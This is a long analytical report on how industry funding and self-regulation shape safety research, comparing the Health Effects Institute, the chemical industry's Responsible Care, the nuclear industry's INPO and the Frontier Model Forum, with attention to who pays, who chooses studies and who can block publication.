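| Working on AI | 48 | 35 | 52 | 58 per cent |
| With an AI ethics paper | 19 | 14 | 16 | 58 per cent |

Of the 33 AI ethics professors whose history could be established, 32 had some financial tie to these companies, counting past employment and funding for graduate study. From 2015 to 2019, all but one of the ethics workshops at NeurIPS, the main machine learning conference, had an organiser with a current or recent company affiliation.

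The 58 per cent figure is uncertain because 16 of the 49 AI ethics professors had published too little about their funding to classify. The true share could be anywhere from 39 to 71 per cent. The figure was also the same for AI professors in general, so companies may have been funding AI expertise of every kind rather than singling out their likely critics. Abdalla and Abdalla acknowledge that the companies' growing interest in AI could confound the comparison, and that four elite universities do not represent the rest. They argue that researchers who need grants will adapt their questions to what funders like, and that critical work is nearly impossible unless companies grant access to their systems, but they don't claim that the companies meant to influence anyone. Industry money now also reaches safety researchers through joint channels such as the AI Safety Fund, which members of the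 Frontier Model Forum support.

Abdalla and Abdalla measured how many academics had taken company money. They did not test whether those academics reached different conclusions from their colleagues, so their count cannot be used to estimate the size of a sponsorship effect.

McCaslin and colleagues come closer to safety findings, because they discuss AI companies' reports on tests of their own models. These reports often omit basic details of method. Some give results only for models with safeguards in place, which may make a model look less dangerous than it would be if users got around them. For its o3 model, OpenAI changed a published biology test from multiple-choice to open-ended questions to make it harder and more realistic. A harder test tends to produce lower scores, which make a model look safer when the test measures a dangerous capability, and outsiders could not judge the change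 without full documentation. These faults of disclosure do not establish that company tests understate danger, and McCaslin and colleagues did not compare company tests with independent ones.

Neither work therefore measures a sponsorship effect on AI safety findings, and applying a ratio from medicine to AI would be a mistake. Sismondo explains that the medical comparisons are possible because most trial reports declare their funding and trials within a field are often similar enough to pool. A comparable study of AI would need company and independent tests of the same model for the same danger, with the same safeguards active. Researchers would also have to state in advance which result suits the funder, since AI developers can gain from alarm as well as from reassurance. An outside tester who needs the developer's permission to examine a model is not fully independent, even if the developer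 pays nothing.

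## The Health Effects Institute: joint funding with independent control

The Health Effects Institute is a non-profit that pays for research on how air pollution affects health. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which sets federal limits on air pollution, founded it in 1980 with vehicle and engine makers, and the two sides split its core costs. Because the companies supply only part of the money and do not govern the institute, it is not strictly a joint industry body. The founders wanted to use industry money for research without the usual sponsorship effect.

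In 1978 and 1979, the head of the EPA and the industry's chief executives discussed finding "a better way to produce science we can trust", according to slides from the Health Effects Institute. The EPA had to decide how strictly to limit exhaust fumes, and the companies would have to pay to meet those limits. If the agency funded a study that found harm, the companies could say it had ordered evidence for rules it already wanted, while few people outside the industry would believe a company-funded study that found none. A shared institute could give each side results that the other would find hard to dismiss.

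By 1986 the EPA and 24 manufacturers were funding the institute, and Congress had asked its audit office, the GAO, to examine it. The GAO's *Air Quality Standards* (1986) covers the institute's structure, the credibility of its research and its success in reducing disputes. Most later descriptions of the safeguards come from the institute itself, so its conduct in difficult cases is better evidence of its independence than its rules are.

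### How the rules keep sponsors away from results

The EPA's head and the main industry sponsors must both approve the institute's directors, who cannot be affiliated with any sponsor. Each side can therefore reject a candidate who seems to favour the other. This veto does less damage than a veto over a joint statement, because each side approves the directors before it knows the research results.

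The directors appoint a Research Committee and a separate Review Committee without asking the sponsors to approve the members. The Health Effects Institute's *Strategic Research Plan 2025–2030* (2025) describes how a study passes through them:

1. Sponsors, scientists and others suggest topics, and sponsors may comment on draft calls for proposals.
2. Outside experts score the applications. The Research Committee chooses among the best, and the directors approve its choice.
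3. The Research Committee follows the work. Independent auditors check studies that involve human subjects or are likely to influence regulation.
4. The Review Committee takes over when the researchers submit their final report. It consults outside reviewers, asks for revisions and writes a critique, which the institute publishes with the report.

The Review Committee is separate because people who have chosen a study and followed it for years want it to succeed. The institute also promises to publish all results, whether or not its sponsors like them, and to release the underlying data as far as confidentiality allows. It takes no position on policy.

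These protections have some gaps. Two newer programmes, one on pollution abroad and one on heavily polluted American communities, do not yet have their own review committees. The Health Effects Institute also lets sponsors' employees sit on committees that advise it on new technologies and fuels, though not on committees that select or review studies.

Unlike the tobacco industry's research council, the institute allows no company representatives on its board and no projects that bypass its scientists.

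### The reanalysis of the particle studies

The institute's hardest test concerned two studies of fine particles, specks of soot and other matter less than 2.5 micrometres across. In 1993 Douglas Dockery and colleagues published the Harvard Six Cities Study, which found higher death rates in more polluted cities. Arden Pope and colleagues reported a similar result in 1995 from a much larger group of volunteers recruited by the American Cancer Society.

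The EPA relied partly on these studies in 1997 when it set new limits on fine particles. Industry representatives and members of Congress then demanded an independent check. Some scientists suspected that the studies had not fully allowed for smoking or lack of exercise, and others objected that the studies used only a few years of pollution measurements. Critics wanted the raw data, but the researchers had promised participants confidentiality.

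Harvard and the American Cancer Society asked the institute to organise the check and offered it full access to the data. The directors appointed a panel of nine experts, including Suresh Moolgavkar and Sverre Vedal, who had published doubts about the evidence. Thirteen teams applied to do the work. The panel chose one from Canadian universities, led by Daniel Krewski of the University of Ottawa, after considering whether applicants had ties to Harvard or had helped to write the EPA's own review of the science. An advisory board included employees of General Motors and Mobil, along with people from the EPA, the American Lung Association and the car workers' union. The board could comment on the plan and on early progress but did not control the analysis.

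A March 1998 agreement set the terms of access to the data. The original scientists kept ownership. Krewski's team worked on a secure computer system, could not share the data without the original scientists' written consent, and had to return or destroy its copies at the end. The original scientists could not change the results but could publish comments on them.

The team first had auditors check each study's records by comparing random samples of 250 questionnaires and 250 death certificates with the computer files. They found few discrepancies but did uncover programming errors. The American Cancer Society analysis had left out 7,706 women who used to smoke and 5,421 women's deaths. Adding them back slightly raised the estimated risk from pollution. The auditors could not check that study's pollution figures because the raw measurements were unavailable. The team instead built a new set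 from government monitoring records and got essentially the same results.

It then repeated the original calculations. The table shows the figures for deaths from all causes, taken from the Health Effects Institute's *Reanalysis of the Harvard Six Cities Study and the American Cancer Society* (2000). The last row is calculated from those figures.

| | Six Cities | American Cancer Society |
|---|---|---|
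| Adults followed | 8,111 | 552,138 |
| Difference in fine particles between the most and least polluted cities, in micrograms per cubic metre | 18.6 | 24.5 |
| Original ratio of death rates | 1.26 | 1.17 |
| Ratio in the reanalysis | 1.28 | 1.18 |
| Reanalysis ratio for a difference of 10 micrograms | 1.14 | 1.07 |

Each ratio is the death rate in the most polluted city divided by the rate in the least polluted, adjusted for differences such as age and smoking. A ratio of 1.28 means that for every 100 people who die in the least polluted city, 128 would die over the same period in a similar population in the most polluted one. If pollution caused the whole difference, 28 of those 128 deaths, or about 22 per cent, would be early deaths due to pollution.

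The two studies agree less closely than the ratios suggest, because the second covered a wider range of pollution. If each extra microgram multiplies the risk by the same factor, the ratio for 10 micrograms is 1.28^(10/18.6), or 1.14, in Six Cities and 1.18^(10/24.5), or 1.07, in the second. The excess risk for the same amount of pollution was therefore about twice as high in Six Cities.

Reproducing the original figures showed that the scientists had calculated correctly, but not that particles caused the deaths. The team therefore also tested other explanations and statistical models. Adding exercise, lung function and marital status did not materially change the link between particles and deaths. When the team accounted for the general decline in particles over the years of the Six Cities Study, the link weakened substantially but remained statistically significant.

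The link between fine particles and deaths weakened when Krewski's team added sulfur dioxide, a gas that also comes from burning fuel, to the American Cancer Society analysis. It also weakened when the team accounted for neighbouring cities tending to have similar pollution and death rates. The team concluded that more than one pollutant might be responsible. The institute's reviewers agreed but warned that the adjustment for neighbouring cities may have gone too far, because fine particles spread across whole regions.

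The outcome is good evidence that the companies did not control the institute, because they were paying about half its costs when it confirmed the figures behind a rule that many in industry opposed. The outcome is weaker evidence of independence from the EPA, which had already relied on the studies. The findings on sulfur dioxide provide some evidence of that independence, since the EPA's critics could use them. The Health Effects Institute's *Revised Analyses of Time-Series Studies of Air Pollution and Health* (2003) provides more, since it followed up the discovery of problems in the statistical model behind most studies of daily pollution and deaths.

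*The EPA's Secret Science*, a hostile Fox News opinion column, still objected after the reanalysis that the American Cancer Society had relied on 70,000 volunteers to question friends, family and neighbours, and that nobody had verified the answers. It also called the exercise data implausible because they showed no difference in death rates between people who exercised heavily and people who did not exercise. These doubts are reasonable, because an audit can show that a computer file matches a questionnaire but not that the answers were true, and a poor measure of exercise makes it harder to rule out exercise as an explanation. But Harvard's scientists had controlled their own data collection, and their study found a stronger link than the American Cancer Society's did.

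The Health Effects Institute's *Annual Report 2025* describes the episode more simply than the institute's own report on the reanalysis did. It says that the reanalysis confirmed the original findings, and does not mention sulfur dioxide. An independent body can also leave out complications when it summarises its results for the public.

### Criticisms and replies

The institute depends on two sponsors, and both must renew their support every five years. A director who wants the institute to survive might avoid questions that would anger either of them. The usual reply is that the sponsors want different things, so a result slanted towards one would antagonise the other. A study the institute published in 2025 fits this reply fairly well. It found that national exhaust limits had probably reduced harm to newborn babies, while local measures against congestion seemed to have had little effect.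 The first finding supports regulating the carmakers' products, and the second is awkward for governments.

This reply fails if the sponsors come to want the same thing. In February 2026 the EPA repealed its 2009 finding that greenhouse gases endanger public health, the basis for limits on vehicle emissions. Roll Call's *EPA’s end to endangerment finding eases rules for carmakers* (2026) reports that the head of the carmakers' trade association called the previous administration's limits "unachievable" in a statement the EPA distributed. The repeal concerned greenhouse gases rather than particles, and it does not show that anyone pressured the institute. But a regulator and an industry that both want weaker rules would have little reason to protect research that supports stricter ones.

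The institute is also slow. The reanalysis took more than three years, from Harvard's request in April 1997 to the report in July 2000. In May 2020 the institute called for studies of air pollution and Covid-19. It published reports on the subject in March and October 2025, and another was still under review at the end of that year. Audits and a second committee take time, and the institute would be less credible without them. Its researchers also publish in journals, so other scientists don't have to rely on the final reports alone.

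Slow research gives opponents of a rule a reason to ask for delay, as the tobacco companies did for decades. The particle reanalysis was harder to misuse in this way because the institute presented the plan for public comment and timed the work for an expected 2002 review of the limits. The EPA had set those limits in 1997 without waiting for the reanalysis. Still, the institute's rules do not stop a sponsor from citing unfinished studies as grounds for delay. Because the institute takes no position on policy, it cannot reply that the existing evidence is strong enough to act on.

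The institute's agenda is also narrow. Its founders created it to study vehicle emissions and other environmental pollutants, and according to its current plan, it has broadened its scope partly "to respond to sponsor concerns". It now studies oil and gas production and works in poorer countries. It plans to study how climate change interacts with air quality, but to leave wider questions of climate and health to others. The institute can defend this as specialisation, and the EPA's latest scientific assessments of four major pollutants cite 38 of its reports. But even the best review of each study would not identify questions that nobody had funded.

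### Funding in 2025 and 2026

The institute's accounts to June 2025 show no overall loss of EPA money but a sharp fall in the grant for its original programme.

| Income, year to June | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| EPA grants for research on air pollution and health | $4.30 million | $2.22 million |
| EPA contracts for energy research | $2.38 million | $5.14 million |
| Industry contributions | $5.27 million | $5.25 million |
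| Other | $1.01 million | $0.64 million |
| Total | $12.97 million | $13.25 million |

The EPA's total contribution rose by about 10 per cent, but its grant for air pollution research fell by 48 per cent. The annual report gives no reason for the fall, which may be partly due to the timing of the institute's work. If all the industry money went to the original programme, the EPA's share of the combined EPA and industry funding for that programme fell from 45 to 30 per cent. The true share is probably somewhat higher, because oil and gas companies help fund the energy programme.

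The EPA's research budget has been uncertain. In its *FY26 Interior, Environment, and Related Agencies Bill Summary* (2025), the House Appropriations Committee proposed cutting the agency's science account by 30.9 per cent. The bill that the House and Senate released in January 2026 would cut it by only 1.6 per cent, to $744 million, according to ECOS's *FY 2026 U.S. House and Senate Appropriations bill released* (2026). These figures cover the whole account, so they do not show how much the institute will receive. E&E News' *EPA research cuts stoke fears over scientific independence* reports that the EPA is breaking up its Office of Research and Development. Participedia, a website on public participation, lists that office among the institute's sponsors.

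The institute continues to operate. Its 2025 annual report still listed the EPA as a sponsor, and the Health Effects Institute's *HEI Energy Publishes Two Investigator Reports* (2026) includes new studies of oil and gas pollution. In its plan, the institute warns that inflation would make even unchanged funding a challenge.

### What depends on having a regulator as co-funder

Competing companies could adopt most of the institute's rules without any government money. They could let outsiders choose the studies, give the final review to a separate committee, hire auditors and promise in advance to publish everything. Because of the institute's rules, employees of General Motors and Mobil could advise on the reanalysis but not stop it.

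The EPA's participation protects the institute in ways that rules alone cannot. The carmakers need the EPA's agreement to choose directors, so they cannot gradually install more compliant ones on their own. Companies that supply all of an institute's money can also close it after a result they dislike. If the carmakers had left in 2000, the EPA's half of the funding could have kept a smaller institute open. This protection against closure weakens as the EPA's share falls.

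The EPA also helped the institute get the particle data by urging Harvard and the American Cancer Society to let other analysts see them. Harvard might well have refused the same request from a body funded only by carmakers, however good that body's rules for handling the data.

### The five questions

1. Who pays? The EPA and the vehicle industry pay for the original programme. The annual report names the companies but gives only a total for their contributions, so outsiders cannot tell whether one of them dominates.

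2. Who chooses what is studied? Sponsors can suggest topics, but independent scientists set the final priorities and choose the studies.

3. Who can block publication? No sponsor can. The Review Committee must approve each report before it appears, so it could delay one on scientific grounds.

4. Who can see the raw data? The institute requires researchers to make data as accessible as they can. When the data are confidential, as in the particle studies, the public has to trust a team that the institute selects.

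5. What happens to a member that fails or breaks ranks? The institute sets no safety standard for its sponsors and issues no statements in their name, so a carmaker or the EPA can dispute a report openly. A sponsor that left would lose its say over future directors. The EPA is the outside backstop against dangerous pollution, but it cannot be a neutral judge of an institute that it helps to fund.

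## Self-policing in chemicals and nuclear power

Unlike the sponsors of the Health Effects Institute, the US chemical and nuclear industries wrote safety rules for their own members, each after a disaster. In December 1984 gas leaked from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed between 3,000 and 10,000 people. US chemical companies responded with a code of conduct called Responsible Care, which began in 1989. The owners of US nuclear power plants had already founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, within a year of the partial meltdown of a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania.

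In both industries, companies had learned that a competitor's accident could badly hurt them. *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (Barnett and King, 2008) quotes a Dow vice president who said Bhopal had taught companies that "if another company had an accident, all of us would be hurt". It also quotes the founding chairman of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), who called each reactor owner "a hostage of each other licensee". Joseph Rees's 1994 history of INPO is titled *Hostages of Each Other*. The two industries had similar motives but gave their self-regulatory bodies very different powers.

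### A code without penalties

The Chemical Manufacturers Association, now the American Chemistry Council, ran Responsible Care. Under an earlier name, this trade association had promised European producers that it would keep their vinyl chloride results secret. It had a reputation to repair. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) reports that the share of the public with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30 to 14 per cent between 1980 and 1990.

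Every member of the association had to adopt the programme's ten principles and six codes, which together listed more than 100 management practices. The codes covered matters such as pollution, plant safety and emergency planning with local communities. They specified practices but set no targets for results. The pollution code, for example, called for an "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without specifying an amount. King and Lenox point out that a company could meet this requirement by using less paper in its offices.

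Members graded their own progress each year, and their chief executives signed the result. Nobody outside the company had to check it. One of the association's board members described its approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a member that persistently ignored the programme, but it had never done so when King and Lenox wrote.

Competition law partly explains this, because it limits the penalties that rivals may agree to impose on each other. The association also needed its members, and a strict code might have driven companies away. Jennifer Nash, who compared the environmental codes of US trade associations, notes that companies can enjoy many of the benefits of an association's lobbying without joining it, so those that left might have lost little.

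### Did members pollute less?

King and Lenox used the reports of toxic emissions that US factories must file with the EPA. Their data covered 3,606 chemical plants, owned by about 1,500 companies, from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by its danger, based on the size of spill that triggers an emergency report. That threshold is one pound for the most toxic chemicals, such as arsenic, and 5,000 pounds for isopropyl alcohol, so a pound of arsenic counted 5,000 times as much as a pound of isopropyl alcohol.

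They then estimated how much a plant of a given size in a given line of business would normally emit each year, and measured how far each plant was above or below that figure. The table gives an invented example in simplified units.

| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Expected emissions for a plant of this size and type | 100 | 80 |
| Actual emissions | 130 | 115 |
| Excess over expectation | 30 | 35 |

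King and Lenox found that members of Responsible Care improved more slowly than non-members. Their measure compared plants with their competitors, so a plant could cut its emissions and still fall further behind. Members were not generally polluting more than before, since the industry's total toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the decade.

When King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between companies or plants, the gap between members and non-members was no longer statistically significant. This test depends on the few companies that joined or left during the period, so it could easily miss a real effect. King and Lenox were cautious about claiming that the programme slowed members' progress, and more confident that it had not sped it up. They also acknowledged that members might have reported their early emissions more fully than other companies, which would have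 made members look dirtier at the start.

A further difficulty is that companies choose whether to join. If those that find pollution hardest to cut are the most likely to join, a simple comparison of members with non-members will make the programme look worse than it is. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, dealt with this partly by looking at pressures on a company's other plants. For example, if regulators in New Jersey press Dow to clean up a plant there, Dow may become more likely to join, which would bring its Louisiana plant into the programme for reasons unconnected with Louisiana. Any change in the Louisiana plant's emissions is then better evidence of the programme's effect. The method assumes that a cleaner process developed in New Jersey does not also make it cheaper to cut pollution in Louisiana.

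The version published in 2013 covers 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001. Membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by an average of 15.9 per cent compared with similar plants outside the programme. Average pollution was falling by about 4 per cent a year, so the increase equals between three and four years of lost progress. An earlier draft, based on fewer plants, found increases of only 7 to 9 per cent in several analyses and no clear difference in the others. The size of the harm is therefore uncertain, but neither the draft nor the published version found that the programme reduced pollution on average.

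### Why a company with a poor record might join

In 1990 the members of Responsible Care tended to be larger, better known and more dependent on chemicals than other chemical companies. They also emitted more pollution than expected for their size and type. King and Lenox suggest that some companies may use a programme like this as a smoke screen. After an accident, a member can tell a court that it followed accepted industry practice, and tell the public that it had made the same commitments as the best companies. This works only while outsiders cannot easily measure how members behave.

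*The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) discusses adverse selection, in which a self-regulation scheme attracts the least careful firms. Careless members then benefit from the reputation of careful ones. If outsiders notice, the careful members have less reason to stay.

But the evidence that companies joined for cover is thin. The association's existing members had to adopt the code, so the 1990 membership largely reflects earlier decisions to join a trade association. King and Lenox found little difference between existing members and the companies that joined or left over the next six years, and no rush of heavily polluting companies to join. Companies with poor records also have an innocent reason to take part, since they have the most to learn from others.

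### Fewer accidents, and calmer investors

The best evidence in the programme's favour comes from two of its critics. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013), their companion study of 2,963 plants, estimated that membership prevented 2.99 accidents per 100 plants each year, a reduction of 69.3 per cent. When the study instead matched members with similar non-members, the estimate fell to 0.66 accidents. The first result implies that about 4.3 accidents per 100 plants would otherwise have occurred each year. If the same baseline applies to the second, the reduction was only about 15 per cent, though the paper still valued it at $180 million a year in avoided losses.

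The same programme could reduce accidents and raise pollution, plausibly because an explosion damages the company's own plant and makes the news, while routine emissions do neither. Companies that had joined together because of Bhopal had good reason to put accidents first.

Barnett and King studied 92 accidents between 1980 and 2000 in which someone was hurt or killed, and tracked the share prices of other companies with chemical operations over the following days. Before Bhopal, an accident cost other companies in the same line of business about 0.3 per cent of their market value. Between Bhopal and the launch of Responsible Care, the loss was about 1.1 per cent, and afterwards it was negligible. The losses that shrank were those following accidents at member companies, and non-members benefited as much as members did.

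Barnett and King think better communication was the likely cause. Members gave thousands of plant tours, met local officials and coordinated their responses after accidents, while the association spent millions on advertising. However, Barnett and King did not measure how much each company communicated, and investors may also have been right to worry less if accidents were becoming rarer. Even so, the programme appears to have protected the industry's reputation without measurably cutting its members' pollution. This success could weaken self-regulation, because companies that no longer suffer from each other's accidents have less reason to police each other.

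### What outside certification added

The association began to overhaul Responsible Care in 2002. Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) reported King and Lenox's criticism of the programme. Yosie, replying for the programme, said that a modernised management system had replaced the old codes. He also cited a United Nations summit's recognition of Responsible Care as one of the world's leading initiatives of its kind. In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King says that, according to a federal government report, his work with Lenox played a direct role in improving the programme.

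From 2005 members had to hire independent auditors, who visited headquarters and a sample of plants. This removed an obvious weakness, since companies no longer assessed themselves. But *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) found no discernible average effect on emissions at 821 plants between 1996 and 2010. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no significant effect on accidents at 1,136 plants over the same period.

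The auditors' task probably explains much of this. They checked that a company had a system for setting and reviewing environmental goals, but the programme still set no emissions level that plants had to meet, so a company could pass with modest goals. The accident result is also compatible with Finger and Gamper-Rabindran's, because their study covered the years before certification, and the programme may already have prevented the accidents that were easiest to prevent. A statistically insignificant result also does not rule out a small benefit.

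The association now publishes figures on its members' performance, including some unfavourable ones. The American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers 2024* (2024) gives a 45 per cent fall in sulphur oxide emissions since 2017 but a 2 per cent rise in hazardous air pollutants. The number of plants reporting such pollutants rose by 14 per cent, so average emissions per reporting plant fell by about 10 per cent, but this could be because the newly reporting plants were small. Without figures for non-members, readers cannot tell how much the programme contributed to these changes.

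### Inspection by peers in the nuclear industry

INPO sends a team to each US nuclear plant about every two years. The team includes INPO staff and engineers and managers on loan from other utilities, who know from experience where a crew is likely to cut corners. They watch operators at work, read maintenance records and question managers. They judge the plant against INPO's standards, which are meant to exceed the legal minimum, and INPO then rates it from 1 (best) to 5.

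INPO shows all the ratings to the chief executives of all its members at an annual meeting. An executive with a poorly rated plant is embarrassed in front of the people whose businesses that plant endangers. The utilities' mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, also requires its members to belong to INPO and considers the ratings when it sets premiums.

INPO cannot close a reactor or fine a member. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, can do both. FINRA, the brokers' self-regulator that AI companies cite as a model, can also fine its members. According to King and Lenox, INPO had twice chosen to reveal its assessment of a plant to the NRC, which ordered a shutdown in one case.

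### Peach Bottom

The Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania shows how much pressure an industry body can apply without the regulator. In December 1985 an INPO team found 431 shortfalls there, 141 of them in staff performance. Some operators were reading unauthorised material at work. The next month INPO's president, Zack Pate, wrote to the chairman of Philadelphia Electric, the plant's owner, that standards were "unacceptably low". He doubted they would improve. These details come from *Incident Chronology at Peach Bottom Atomic Power Plant*, which TMIA, a local campaign group, compiled using press reports.

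INPO's inspectors had found serious problems and reported them to the right person. Yet the plant kept running for at least another fourteen months, until the NRC ordered both reactors to shut down on 31 March 1987 because of operator misconduct. INPO then increased the pressure, calling the plant "an embarrassment to the industry and to the nation" in a further report, and the company's president resigned in February 1988.

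The report may well have forced him out, but by then the company had two idle reactors and needed the NRC's consent to restart them, so INPO's criticism had become expensive to ignore. INPO's earlier private warning, made while the plant was still earning money, had much less effect.

### What secrecy buys and costs

INPO keeps its plant reports and ratings confidential. The case for this is strong but limited. An operator who admits a mistake to a visiting engineer gives other plants a chance to avoid it, but might say nothing if the admission could appear in a newspaper or a lawsuit. Utilities might also lend fewer of their best people to inspection teams if frank criticism of another company could end up in court.

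The secrecy that accompanies this candour disadvantages the public. People living near Peach Bottom did not know in early 1986 that the industry's own inspectors considered the plant badly run. Outsiders also cannot compare INPO's private ratings with what utilities say about their safety, as historians eventually compared tobacco companies' internal documents with their public statements. In *Critical Mass Energy Project v. NRC* (1992), a campaign group sought INPO reports that the NRC held. The federal appeals court in Washington let the agency withhold them, because INPO had supplied them voluntarily and did not normally make them public.

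This secrecy is still less harmful than the chemical companies' pledge over vinyl chloride, which kept information from regulators as well as the public. NRC staff can read INPO's evaluations at the plants, but the public can't, so people have to trust the NRC to act on what it reads and have little way of finding out when it doesn't.

### The hole at Davis-Besse

In March 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio discovered a large cavity in the lid of the reactor vessel. The cooling water contained boric acid, which helps control the reaction. Some of this water had leaked through a cracked nozzle, and the acid had eaten through about six inches of steel, leaving only a thin stainless steel lining to hold in the high-pressure water.

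The leak had lasted for years. In 1988, the NRC had warned the industry about boric acid corrosion. At Davis-Besse, rust and acid deposits had repeatedly clogged filters inside the reactor building. Neither INPO's regular inspections nor the NRC, which keeps its own inspectors at every plant, stopped the damage.

INPO's teams may have missed the problem because they mostly see a plant while it is running, when nobody can closely examine the lid. But they are also supposed to notice bad habits, such as replacing clogged filters without tracing the cause. Alternatively, a team may have criticised the plant's maintenance and the owner may have ignored the criticism, as Philadelphia Electric had done. The first would be a failure of inspection and the second a failure of enforcement, which need different remedies. Outsiders cannot establish which happened because the reports are confidential.

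One near miss does not prove peer inspection useless. No commercial reactor in the United States has melted down since Three Mile Island, but the NRC also tightened its rules after 1979, and utilities had strong financial reasons to run their plants more reliably. Davis-Besse is a reason not to treat the regulator and the industry body as fully independent checks, because both relied heavily on what the owner told them and both could be reassured by a plant that seemed to be running well.

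### Sanctions or shared fate?

Rees judged INPO highly successful, and King and Lenox summarise his reasons for the contrast with Responsible Care: INPO had fewer members, regulation limited competition between them, and the NRC stood behind it as a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". These influences are difficult to separate because the nuclear industry had all of them at once.

Having few companies must have made self-policing easier in nuclear power. A few dozen utilities owned reactors, while King and Lenox counted about 1,500 chemical companies, most of them outside the association. In the 1980s most utilities also sold electricity in protected territories, so an engineer could help another company run its plant better without helping it take customers. The law also gave reactor owners a shared interest in safety, because they must all contribute to the compensation after a sufficiently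 costly nuclear accident, wherever it happened.

But companies can respond to a shared fate in different ways. Chemical companies also suffered from each other's accidents after Bhopal, and much of their response was to improve communication. King and Lenox observe that a trade association can protect its members' reputation by changing perceptions instead of solving the underlying problem. Reactor owners had less scope for this, because good public relations would not satisfy a regulator that could shut down their reactors.

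Two episodes suggest that sanctions matter a good deal. When the chemical industry added outside auditors but no required level of performance, neither emissions nor accidents measurably changed. At Peach Bottom, INPO had told the owner what was wrong and fellow utilities had strong reasons to want improvement, but the largest changes came after the NRC had closed the plant. Utilities probably accepted such intrusive inspections because the industry had few members and an accident at one could hurt them all. The NRC's power to close plants seems to explain why a stubborn owner eventually had to respond to the findings.

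This conclusion is tentative, partly because INPO's successes are as hard to see as its failures. Other plants may have improved quietly after a bad rating, without any help from the NRC. There is also no comparison group, so INPO has never faced the kind of test that Responsible Care failed. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger note that researchers struggle to identify a programme's effect when nearly every company in an industry joins at the same time.

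### The five questions

1. Who pays? The members pay for both programmes. A chemical company also chooses and pays its own certifiers, who might lose business if they were too strict, whereas INPO assembles the teams that inspect nuclear plants.

2. Who chooses what is studied? Chemical companies set their own targets, and auditors check the systems for pursuing them. INPO's staff and visiting peers decide what to examine at a plant, under a board drawn mainly from the industry.

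3. Who can block publication? The chemical association could not stop King and Lenox, because federal law makes companies report their toxic emissions. INPO can keep its evaluations from the public, and the courts have supported it.

4. Who can see the raw data? Anyone can consult the chemical emissions reports, though these cover only one part of Responsible Care and depend on companies' own measurements. INPO's members and the NRC can see much of what its inspectors find. Residents and independent researchers usually have to wait for a leak or an accident.

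5. What happens to a member that fails or breaks ranks? For its first decade Responsible Care offered slow members advice and gentle pressure. Barnett and King cite a report that new leaders later disciplined some of them. A poorly rated nuclear plant faces embarrassment before other chief executives, higher premiums and possible referral to the NRC. The NRC is a strong outside backstop, but the chemical industry's regulators enforce the law and not the association's code. Neither body offers much protection to a member that wants to warn the public about another company's plant.

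## The Frontier Model Forum, 2023 to 2026

The Frontier Model Forum is the main joint industry body of the companies that build the most capable AI models. It publishes guidance, supports research and passes sensitive information between its members. Unlike the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, it has no mandate to inspect or penalise them, so readers of its statements depend on what members choose to tell it and what it chooses to publish.

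### Members, board and money

Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft launched the Frontier Model Forum on 26 July 2023. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024, and these six were still the only members in mid-2026. A member must be able to develop or deploy frontier models at scale. The Forum counts a model as frontier if it outperforms every other model that has been in wide use for at least 12 months, so a company can be about a year behind the leader and still qualify.

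The Frontier Model Forum's *Membership*, as it stood in September 2024, also required member companies to publicly acknowledge that frontier models pose "both public safety and societal risks" and to have safety reviews that can delay or suspend a release. The tobacco companies' research council had no comparable requirements. A body whose members have all acknowledged the risks cannot easily deny them, though it can still understate how large they are.

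An operating board with one employee from each member oversees the Forum. The Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* lists their job titles. Four of the six work in policy or public affairs, including Anthropic's head of global affairs and OpenAI's head of national security policy. Microsoft sent its chief responsible AI officer, and Amazon sent a director from its cloud business. People in such jobs know how lawmakers will react to a statement, which helps the Forum get lawmakers' attention but may also make its texts blander.

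In 2023 the founders promised outsiders some influence through an Advisory Board. The Frontier Model Forum's *Our purpose* said the board would guide the Forum's priorities and draw on "a diversity of backgrounds and perspectives". Neither the annual report nor the governance description on the Forum's website in September 2026 mentions such a board.

Members' fees fund the Forum. Its revenue was $2 million in the 2024 financial year and $3 million in 2025, less than a quarter of the Health Effects Institute's income in the year to June 2025. If the six members paid equal shares, each would have paid $500,000 in 2025, but the annual report gives only the total.

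The Forum concentrates on risks to public safety and security, especially chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and advanced cyberattacks. It also takes some interest in models that act on their own. Its stated focus leaves out lost jobs, discrimination, invasions of privacy and the effects of chatbots on their users' mental health. A narrow scope lets a small staff work with specialists, and other organisations study the omitted subjects. But people can already sue over several of these harms, so the Forum's silence about them also serves its members' legal interests.

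### The AI Safety Fund

In October 2023 the four founders and a group of philanthropic donors committed more than $10 million to the AI Safety Fund, which gives grants to outside researchers. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcing Chris Meserole as Executive Director and the New AI Safety Fund* lists four donors: Jaan Tallinn, Eric Schmidt, and the Packard and McGovern foundations. The announcement does not separate the companies' money from the donors'.

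At first the companies kept some distance from the choice of grantees. The Meridian Institute administered the fund with support from an advisory committee of independent experts, company experts and experienced grantmakers. The first round gave $4 million to 12 recipients, whom the fund had invited to apply. The Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants* states that the fund would pay only for research on deployed models. Grantees therefore could not use the money to study a model before its release, when a bad result might still delay the release.

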